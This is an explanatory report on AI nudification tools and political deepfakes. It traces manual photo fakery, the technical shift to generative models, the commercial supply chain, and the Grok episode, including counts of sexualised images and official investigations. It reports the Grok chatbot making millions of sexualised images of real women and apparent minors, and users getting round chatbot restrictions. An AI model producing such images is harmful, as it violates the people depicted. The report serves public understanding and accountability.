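# AI nudification and mass-produced political propaganda: how they differ from manual photo editing

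## What could manual photo editing already do, and what do generative models add?

Photo manipulation means altering a photograph so that it shows something the camera did not record. From the nineteenth century until about 2017, people did this through manual editing, making each change themselves in a darkroom or, later, with software such as Photoshop. A generative model, by contrast, is a program trained on many examples that produces new images, video, audio or text from a user's description of the result.

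Nudification means using a generative model to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual or undressed image of them. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers sexual or nude images, whether real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Generative models also have political uses. A synthetic political ad contains AI-generated images, video or voices and comes from an identifiable campaign or group. A covert campaign is propaganda whose sponsor stays hidden, often behind fake accounts or fake news sites.

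People tend to call all of these "deepfakes". The engineer Matthew Stamm told National Geographic that the word first meant a video in which AI had swapped one person's face for another's, and that it now covers many other AI-made fakes. In the wider sense, a deepfake is any realistic synthetic media showing a real person doing or saying something they never did or said.

### Fakes made by hand

Photographers were putting one person's head on another's body long before AI. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the photographer Levin Corbin Handy made a picture of Ulysses S. Grant with his troops by pasting Grant's head onto another man's body, then pasting the result onto a photograph of Confederate prisoners of war. In the 1870s, the Paris portraitist Eugène Appert sold a series of photographs of supposed atrocities by the Paris Commune. He photographed the locations, posed actors, pasted on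 other people's heads from his own portraits and from prison photographs, and painted in smoke and blood. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) describes this method as the still-image version of a face-swapped video, and adds that the series seems to have convinced much of the French public.

Soviet retouchers of Stalin's time mostly removed people from photographs. In April 1937 Stalin was photographed walking along the Moscow-Volga Canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police. After Yezhov's fall, a retoucher airbrushed him out and painted canal water where he had stood, as NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* shows. Retouchers used airbrush, ink and scalpel, and the work was hard because they had to invent whatever the removed person had been blocking. When they removed the official Abel Yenukidze from a group portrait,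 they had to paint a new suit for one of the remaining men. In other pictures they moved the remaining figures to close the gap. A review for the Hoover Institution of David King's book *The Commissar Vanishes*, which collects these images, calls them "minor masterpieces". To work, the altered images needed both skilled retouching and state control of newspapers and publishers. Even with that control, enough originals survived for King to print the two versions side by side.

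By the 1990s, people could make fake nude photographs on a home computer. In April 1998 the actress Alyssa Milano was about to sue several online firms for selling nude pictures of her and other stars. Some of the pictures in this trade were film stills, but many were fakes in which someone had used software to paste a star's face onto a stranger's nude body. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Melrose Place’ Star Hopes to Pull Plug on Sex Sites* also describes a cast photograph from the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* in which someone had digitally undressed the two actresses. Nudification tools now automate that kind of edit. Doing it by hand required skill with the software, a clear picture of the face and, for a paste-up, a body at roughly the same angle. Copies were already cheap in 1998, with whole galleries selling for under $100 or given away on newsgroups, but each new fake still took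 someone's labour. That probably helps explain why the fakes showed famous people, since there were plenty of photographs of them to work from and an audience that made the effort worthwhile.

The best-documented political case is from February 2004, when John Kerry was the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination. A picture circulated online of a young Kerry at an anti-war rally beside Jane Fonda, the actress whom Vietnam veterans had nicknamed "Hanoi Jane". The photographer Ken Light recognised Kerry's half as his own, taken in June 1971, when Fonda was not on the platform. Someone had copied it from his agency's website, added Fonda and put a false Associated Press credit in the corner. Fonda's half came from a 1972 photograph by Owen Franken. Museum of Hoaxes' *Hanoi John* notes that the same agency offered both pictures online, so the forger needed to download two files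 and have a working knowledge of Photoshop.

London Freelance Branch's *Fonda fake furore* points out that in the faked photo of John Kerry and Jane Fonda at a rally, the light falls from two directions. The *Daily Mail* and the *Mail on Sunday* printed it anyway. The photographer Ken Light could disprove it because he still had the negative of his original photo, though one website insisted that the original was the hoax and that somebody had edited Fonda out.

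Political fakes can be cruder than this and still spread. In 2019, Britt Paris and Joan Donovan coined the term "cheap fakes" for misleading media made without AI, by simple editing, slowing, cropping or a false caption. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, they argue that successful deception has never required advanced technology. That year, somebody slowed down a recording of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed to slur her words, and many commenters thought she looked drunk, according to MIT's *Slowing down footage*. Good Morning America found one copy on Facebook with more than 2.5 million views. So the quality of the forgery was often not the main limit on political deception. It mattered much more for sexual images, and most of all for video.

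### What each automated method removed from the job

Face-swapping came first. In December 2017, Reddit users were using a face-swap model to make dozens of nude images of women celebrities (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). A typical face-swap program trains on many pictures of two people. One part, shared by both people, learns to reduce any face to a short code for expression, angle and lighting. Two other parts each learn to redraw one person's face from that code. To make the swap, the program encodes the performer's face in every frame of a video and redraws it with the part trained on the other person.

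Generative models removed the frame-by-frame work of faking video. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second is 300 pictures that must be consistent with each other, and fake video had been too complicated for everyone except film studios and high-level artists, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). By January 2018, people with no programming experience could use an app to make it, Engadget (2018) reported. The app took eight to twelve hours to process one brief clip, according to Dazed. It also needed a large set of photographs of the target and a suitable video to put the face into.

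DeepNude, an application that went on sale in June 2019, turned a single photograph of a clothed woman into a nude image in about 30 seconds, according to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. The free version put a large watermark on the result, while the $50 version added only a small "FAKE" label that anyone could crop out. The program used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model generates images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. It was trained on more than 10,000 nude photographs, all of women, so it worked only on women and added a vulva to pictures of men. It did best on sharp, well-lit swimsuit photographs and failed on those taken from odd angles.

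DeepNude's anonymous creator defended the program by saying that anybody could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. He had a point on time alone, since Vice put the manual job at several minutes for a skilled editor, and DeepNude cut that only to half a minute. But DeepNude's users didn't need editing skill, and they didn't need a second photograph because the program generated the body itself.

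The creator withdrew it within days. By then, AFP (2019) reported, critics were already worried about the copies still in circulation, and in July Poynter (2019) found the code on a popular hosting site. The same article described how Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore, came across a nude version of a photograph of herself in a sex forum. She had been clothed in the original, taken months earlier.

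GANs were unreliable, and their pictures often looked wrong. Diffusion models displaced them in 2022. In training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. A user no longer needs a source picture of the scene, because the model can produce an image of a scene nobody photographed.

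Two diffusion models released in 2022 differed in how much control their makers kept over them. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April, was a closed model that people could use only through the company's own service, so OpenAI could filter requests, block celebrity names and suspend users. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released in August, was an open-weight model. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and run or alter them outside the company's control. Users who did so could disable its built-in filter for sexual content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 successfully and at scale to make intimate images of particular people, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. Openness may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had also filtered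 sexual material out of its training data, while Stability AI had trained on weakly curated web images that contained a lot of it.

Diffusion models can also repaint part of an existing photograph, which is called inpainting. The user marks a region, and the model generates new content for it while leaving the rest unchanged. Because the model works from the surrounding picture, it can match the light, skin tone and perspective. The Soviet retoucher did this by hand when he painted a missing suit, and the Kerry forger failed to match the light. When inpainting is used on clothing, the face, room and pose in the resulting image are all genuine.

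A general model cannot reproduce what a private person looks like from every side. Fine-tuning addresses this by training a copy of the model, or a small add-on to it, a little further on pictures of that person. A technique released in September 2022 needed only three to five reference photographs, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The usual method now is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the model is a large table of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer becomes W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, retraining it means adjusting a million numbers, whereas LoRA adjusts only 16,000 when B has eight columns and A has eight rows.

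*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer are enough to train an add-on that lets an image model reproduce a person's likeness. The paper counts almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people. Once one person has trained a likeness, others can make any number of images from it, whereas a Photoshop artist must start again for each new fake.

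Video followed the same course. By 2025, open-weight image-to-video models could animate a single photograph into a short clip, without footage of the person or a performer to swap them onto. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected sexual fakes from an anonymous image board over 41 days in early 2026. Their collection gives some idea of how people now use these methods. It contained 8,203 videos, mostly five to eight seconds long, and 13,539 images that a detector (software that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media) classed as AI-generated. Only another 2,363 images were undressing edits that the detector had missed, in which most of the photograph was real. "Undressing" is therefore a rather narrow name for this material. More than half of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

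The latest step was to build these capabilities into ordinary chatbots, which edit an uploaded photograph in response to a typed request. The user doesn't have to install anything or find one of the many specialist sites. In December 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. The pictures appeared directly in the comment section, so the same request both made and published an image. These chatbots run on closed models, so their makers can prevent such misuse, but only if they make the chatbots refuse these requests.

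None of these methods is limited to sexual images. A campaign that wants a fake picture of its opponent on stage with someone unpopular no longer has to find two photographs that fit together, and it can use text generators to write posts and articles to go with the picture.

### Why the three harms are wrong in different ways

An intimate fake wrongs the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Early sexual deepfakes often seem not to have been meant to deceive. Popova, in *Reading out of context*, found that small communities on the sites where they circulated took some trouble to present the videos as fakes and keep them among themselves, though the women shown had not agreed to that either. 404 Media points out that such images do victims psychological and material damage without having to be believable.

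Most Americans seem to share this view. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed US adults and found that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people think it less wrong, though labelling other deepfakes made a substantial difference. They concluded that the law should treat sexual deepfakes like other non-consensual pornography and leave the rest to defamation law, which deals with damaging falsehoods.

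Philosophers disagree about what makes sexual deepfakes wrong. According to Stone's summary in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn argues that using anyone's likeness in sexual content requires their consent, however the content was made. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) argues that it is wrong to combine different women's body parts into a pliable figure that cannot consent to anything.

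Carl Öhman posed the hardest case, in which someone makes a sexual deepfake of an acquaintance, nobody else can ever see it, and the acquaintance never finds out. Öhman thinks most people would still object, yet it is difficult to say how this differs from a private fantasy, which few would condemn. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) replies that no such deepfake exists, since any real one could be shared. This does not resolve the philosophical puzzle, but it is a good enough answer for practical purposes, because a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak.

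Deception can still make the harm worse. A victim told the law professor Danielle Citron that it felt as though thousands of people had seen her naked, Vice reported. But a label reading "fake" would not have undone the harm to her.

A label can help much more with a political ad, because the main harm is that voters believe something false. After the American Civil War, photographers put the head of the Confederate president Jefferson Davis on a picture of a woman, to mock a rumour that he had tried to escape in petticoats. Viewers who get the joke are not misled. The Kerry composite was harmful because people believed it showed a real event. A political ad also has a known sponsor who can be held responsible for it.

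The defining wrong of covert campaigns is that they hide who is speaking. This is wrong even if every statement in them is true, because readers judge a message partly by who sent it and why. The Kerry picture also partly hid its source. Its credit named a news agency that had not produced it, and people forwarded it by email with no author attached. In a Mail & Guardian (2004) report, Ted Sampley, who ran a website for veterans against Kerry, said he had kept the picture off his site because he suspected a forgery, but had sent it to six friends. "It's a pyramid," he said. "I have no idea where it was going or not."

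One fake can involve more than one of these wrongs. Ding and colleagues note that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found tens of thousands of sexual fakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. The images violated the women shown, whether or not anyone believed they were real, and they can also affect who is willing to hold public office.

All three wrongs were possible with scissors and glue, but they were rare because someone with the skill had to think a particular target worth the time. Generative models have removed most of that labour. If this only makes the same harms more common, the old rules may be enough, given far more enforcement. If it also changes the harms, by exposing people no forger would have bothered with or by making a hidden speaker sound like a crowd, the rules themselves have to change.

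## How do nudification tools work, and who supplies them?

Users of nudification tools usually upload a photograph to a website or app, pick an effect from a menu and pay less than a dollar. The service sends the photograph to a generative model and returns the result within minutes. Undressing edits use inpainting, in which the model replaces the clothed area with a body it generates to fit the pose, based on the nude pictures in its training data. The result reveals nothing about the person's real body because the model cannot detect what is under the clothes.

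The person running a nudification site may have built very little of the technology behind it. Ding and colleagues mapped the supply chain from more than a hundred sources and divided it into eleven categories of technology. Training datasets, generative models and user interfaces produce the images, and distribution channels spread them. Creation communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores bring people to the tools. Developer platforms store models and code, service providers such as web hosts keep the sites online, and payment processors collect the money. Most of these businesses exist for other purposes, and several of the largest forbid nudification in their rules.

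### Training data and models

The supply chain for nudification tools starts with pictures gathered from the web, often without the knowledge of the people in them. Ding and colleagues report that several of the large public datasets used to train image models contain pornography, intimate images published without consent, or known child abuse material. A model trained on such data can generate naked bodies whether or not its developers intended it to.

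Removing sexual pictures from the training data helps less when a model's weights are public, because users can fine-tune the model to produce such pictures anyway. The developers of one open-weight video model said they had filtered out all inappropriate material, but the model accounted for 66.5% of the sexual videos that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan, an anonymous forum.

That study is useful because it starts from the fakes themselves, whereas earlier ones examined websites and model collections. Cui and colleagues took 3,661 archived threads, with 80,366 posts, from a board where people ask strangers to make such images. They used classifiers to identify the sexual fakes among the pictures. They also checked 200 videos by hand and, because over 98% were AI-made sexual content, included all the videos in the dataset. This gave them 24,105 pictures and videos.

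They then used a commercial detector to identify the model most likely to have made each one. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to a newer open-weight model. These figures are the detector's best guesses, and they exclude undressing edits, for which it is unreliable. But the leading models for both images and video were all open-weight, and their lead over the rest is too large for a few wrong guesses to explain.

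### Fine-tuned variants and the sites that host them

Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 image-model variants fine-tuned to depict real people. Most were on Civitai, a model-sharing site, where uploaders had tagged 34,439 of them "Celebrity". Users downloaded those nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the most popular variants were trained on about 200 photographs of the person, ten times the minimum needed.

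The researchers read the variants' names, tags and descriptions but generated no images, so they could not measure how many variants people used to make sexual pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had the tag "nude". These figures probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The rule covered the sample images on a variant's page but did not clearly cover the variant itself, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-suggestive samples.

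A few enthusiasts made many of the variants. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one made 975 and about half shared just one. Users could tip them in the site's own currency, but tips for all these variants came to roughly $1,500, so few uploaders can have been motivated by tips.

Once a variant is public, it is hard to withdraw. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger model-sharing platform, according to reporting cited by Ding and colleagues. When Transformer asked about this for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's spokeswoman said its team was always looking for content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report any they found. Cui and colleagues followed links shared by 4chan users to 4,216 working models, 1,451 of them openly sexual. Nearly all the sexual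 models came through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once, but all of those were still available.

People mostly use these variants to make fakes of celebrities, because celebrities have plenty of photographs to train on and many people will want the result. Newer tools can make a fake of a private person from one picture. The 4chan figures fit this pattern, since the version of Stable Diffusion with the most ready-made variants produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others.

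### The Hugging Face audit

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", web pages on which anyone can run a model without installing it. Bouchaud and Semenzin audited Spaces for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). They first had a language model read the code of the most-liked Spaces, up to 100 in each of 14 kinds of task. Of those that produced images or video, only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture.

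The missing filters matter because most of the models tested can make such images. The researchers gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words to undress her, and seven did. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, but Ding and colleagues cite reporting that users had got both to strip women down to bikinis.

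For the last part of the audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what users typed and always returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests, or about three in five of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture.

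It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, though the researchers call it one because they had not presented their Spaces as sexual. A few new Spaces may not attract typical users, and someone who gets an error message may retry with slightly different wording and be counted twice. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, a plain picture editor drew mostly sexual requests, so anyone who runs one without a filter is probably running a nudification tool, even if they didn't intend to.

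AI Forensics followed up in August with a prototype that finds such Spaces automatically. By then, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee had written to the company that hosts them to ask how it reviewed these tools before they became public.

### Paid websites, apps and chatbots

Most people who want a fake don't use an AI model directly. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) studied 20 websites that sell nudification. They found the sites through campaign groups and "top apps" articles, then browsed each one in July 2024 as a new customer would, recording its features, warnings and prices. They thought it unethical to upload anyone's photograph, so their findings describe what the sites advertised, which may be more than some of them delivered.

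Eighteen of the 20 tools offered automatic undressing, and nine could also place the person in a sexual scene. Nineteen specialised in women. Half required users to have the consent of the person shown, although several stated this only in their terms of service, and none checked that users had it.

The average price was $0.31 an image on the cheapest paid plan, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. One of the 20 sites charged $20 and passed each photograph to a human "expert" who edited it with AI tools. The automated sites were about 65 times cheaper, which gives a rough idea of what the remaining human labour costs.

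In 2024, eight sites gave free samples but blurred them or covered them with a large mark so that users would pay for a clean copy. Free results now seem easier to get. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, December 2026) describes a test of ten sites that Mantzarlis ran with Benjamin Shultz for the publication Indicator. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began making a nude version without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Most sites do not disclose which model they run, but at least two of those tested sent the picture to a model that they labelled as an open-weight one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

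Mobile apps offer the same functions, sometimes without advertising them. Face-swap apps, for example, can turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexually explicit one. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, audited such apps and judged most unsafe. App stores make such software easy to find, make it look respectable, and take a share of the revenue. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in images or put them in minimal clothing. The apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Many users may have wanted an ordinary photo editor, so neither figure measures how much people used the apps for nudification.

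Requests to the chatbot Grok are easier to count, because users posted them publicly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came in the two weeks around New Year. X restricted the function in January, and Grok appears to have stopped complying, but users still posted more than 15,000 such requests in March.

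### How users find the tools

In March 2026, ISD found 181 websites that would make sexual images or videos from an uploaded photograph. Together they had more than 40 million visitors a month. ISD also found that about 52% of visits to the ten largest sites were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. Another 25% came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising.

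Advertising probably matters more than its 2.7% share suggests, since someone who first arrives through an advertisement may return directly. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools in 2025, although it promised a crackdown that June. The article also reports at least 4,431 more that had appeared since 4 December. Some of these led to services that did not produce the promised nudes, so scammers also seem to be exploiting the demand.

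*(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, describes how promoters of these tools avoid moderation. Their advertisements use blurred pictures and words like "spicy" to hint at what the tool does, and link to a harmless-looking address that forwards visitors to the real one. On X, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, posted more than 74,000 near-identical recommendations for one service in under a year. The busiest accounts got almost no response, so the network's size is a poor measure of its effect. Patane also saw Grok recommend nudification sites, with links, to users who asked which one was best.

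Search engines are a more productive target. They tend to rank university and government websites highly, so promoters planted documents full of nudification keywords on dozens of them, including Harvard Business School's. They also used an AI writing tool to produce articles designed to rank well on Google. These promoters are often affiliates who don't work for the service but earn a share of what the customers they bring in spend. Eight of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study had affiliate schemes, and those that published their rates paid 25% to 50%.

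### Hosting, sign-in and payment

A nudification site needs the same services as any online shop, and mostly buys them from the same companies. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 sites for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. A year later, ISD found that 58% of the 181 sites it studied used Cloudflare, and that Namecheap had registered 36% of the addresses. These suppliers have millions of customers, and ISD does not suggest that they knew what the sites were for.

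Losing such a supplier can force a site to close. MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users that hosted sexual deepfakes and a forum for their makers, shut down in May 2025. Its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and they had lost data. But most nudification sites are easier to rebuild than a large archive, and ISD notes that their standard software lets them move quickly to another host.

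Taking payment is harder for nudification sites, because card companies may refuse their business. Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied took cryptocurrency, and five took nothing else. Four gave customers a 10% to 20% discount for using cryptocurrency. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards.

When ISD followed the payments on 28 nudification sites, it found card options that ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for the card company to see what the customer is buying. At least four of the sites accepted an in-app currency that users of the messaging service Telegram buy through Apple's or Google's store. One large site recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts on cash-transfer apps, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

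Nobody outside the business knows how much money it makes. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated the websites' turnover at up to $36 million, which they believe was the first such estimate. One service claims to have paid its affiliates $2.6 million, at commission rates of up to 40%. If that is true, those affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, but Patane could not verify the claim, and the service has a reason to exaggerate.

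Traffic is easier to estimate, although the figures do not match well. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* put visits to ten leading sites at more than 10 million in October 2025. A year later, Mantzarlis reported more than 38 million for the biggest sites. The two lists may differ, so use did not necessarily almost quadruple. ISD's ten largest sites had 161 million visits in the three months from December 2025, or about 54 million a month. ISD included general image editors and face-swap sites that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors must have come for something else, so Indicator's totals are the better guide to deliberate nudification.

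### A few makers and many users

There are fewer suppliers of nudification tools than websites offering them. Five of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study sold access to their model for $20 to $299 a month, which let customers open nudification sites under other names without knowing how the model works. In a shorter article for USENIX, a computing association, the researchers call this a "modular abuse economy". ISD looked for shared icons, servers and contact addresses among the 28 sites it examined closely, and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to have a common operator. An operator with several sites can aim each at a different audience and keep running the others if one goes down.

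Skilled individuals also sell their work directly. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a mainstream freelance site, 82.8% of which offered features that could produce deepfakes. Some sellers offered to train custom sexual models on request. Three-quarters of the sellers joined in 2025.

Others work for free, at least at first. Creation communities, where people swap tools and advice, have existed since 2017, when the first large one formed on Reddit. It had over 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many of them moved to MrDeepFakes. On the 4chan board, people post a photograph and say what they want, and someone with the skill may post the result in reply. The board therefore also distributes the results, as do file-sharing sites and Telegram. On Telegram, ISD found at least 36 nudification bots and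 two public channels for the results, each with about 74,000 members.

Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests on the board and matched 22.6% of them to a reply with a fake of the same person. The real rate is probably higher, because their face-matching software misses unclear faces. A few people supplied a disproportionate share of the items. Sixty-one users who posted under a name and had shared at least five fakes made 20.66% of the total, and one of them made 780. About nine in ten posts on the board were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the remaining items came from a similarly small group or thousands of occasional makers.

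The named producers also influenced what other people asked for. Requests surged when the most prolific one opened a new thread. Some producers accepted only pictures of people the requester knew, and a few wanted the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Several appeared to treat the free images as advertising for private commissions. Seventeen of the 61 also gave advice on equipment and on training models, so some requesters may learn to make the fakes themselves.

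## How many people are targeted, and how are they harmed?

Nobody has a full count of nudification victims. Fakes of private people mostly circulate in closed chats or obscure forum threads, and many of the people depicted never find out. The Grok episode is the best-documented exception because the chatbot posted its pictures publicly, so researchers could count them.

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. Users can publicly send requests to Grok's account on X. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that Grok could now edit pictures and videos there. Users could do this to other people's posts without their permission or knowledge, according to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Live Coverage* for the magazine Futurism.

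Requests to undress women and girls multiplied between 28 and 31 December. Many users first asked for a bikini and then, further down the thread, for something more explicit. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many.

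Musk first responded publicly on 2 January, with a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The Grok account posted that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*), but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers are doing. The editing function stayed open to everyone for several more days.

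X then restricted the function to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still undress people. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block such requests wherever the results were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis after that but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

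Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website, where reporters could still make nude pictures of real people on 15 January. On X, Grok seems to have stopped complying with such requests, as ISD found. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected US official on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly.

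### The official investigations

Governments reacted within days. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken, French prosecutors and Malaysia's communications regulator promised to investigate, and several countries blocked Grok. The formal cases have moved much more slowly.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and limit its spread. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation doesn't cover xAI because the act gives Ofcom little power over images that people make with a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation further because X had fixed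 a gap in its age checks for pornography, according to the regulator's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It would now focus on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, but had made no findings on either at that point.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026, the week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If Vergnolle is right that the law required X to cover Grok in those reports, the Commission could act on the omission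 without establishing how many illegal images there were.

The French case is a criminal inquiry with a broader scope. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of the inquiry, which also concerns Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of extremist content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters's *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

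California opened an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states on 23 November against SpaceX, which now owns both xAI and X. The two states allege that the company misled people about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy" mode without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*).

According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, the company replied that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its protections, and that it had promptly tightened those protections. "Promptly" is hard to accept, because X didn't bar the Grok account from undressing real people until three weeks after Musk announced the feature.

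Victims have also sued, including three teenagers in Tennessee and the commentator Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk. St. Clair said that Grok altered pictures of her, including one of her at 14. xAI countersued her, and in July it sued a user it accused of making child abuse material. It also reports such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports. The center has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports are useless because they lack key information.

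### How many images Grok made

The most quoted figure for the episode is 3 million sexualised images. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures, and the scaling is simple:

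- 12,995 out of 20,000 is 65%, and 65% of 4.62 million is about 3 million.
- 101 out of 20,000 is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 4.62 million is about 23,000.

The first estimate is precise because the sample is large. Another random 20,000 images would probably have changed it by no more than 1%, or about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much rougher because it depends on only 101 pictures. Random variation in a count like that is about its square root, here 10, and the usual 95% range is twice that on each side, so CCDH could easily have found 81 or 121. That sampling error of about 20% either way gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that number is the middle of the range.

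Mistakes in sorting the pictures could matter more than sampling error. Missorting one picture in a thousand could raise or lower the count of 101 by 20. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially a computer-generated one.

A second sample gives a lower rate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (5 January 2026) analysed over 20,000 Grok images. Google's Gemini model classified 2% as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Researchers checked these by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing, about 0.15% of the sample and less than a third of CCDH's rate. Sampling error alone would not explain the gap, but the two groups used different criteria and covered different days, so both may be right. The lower rate would still mean about 7,000 such pictures if it held across all of Grok's images.

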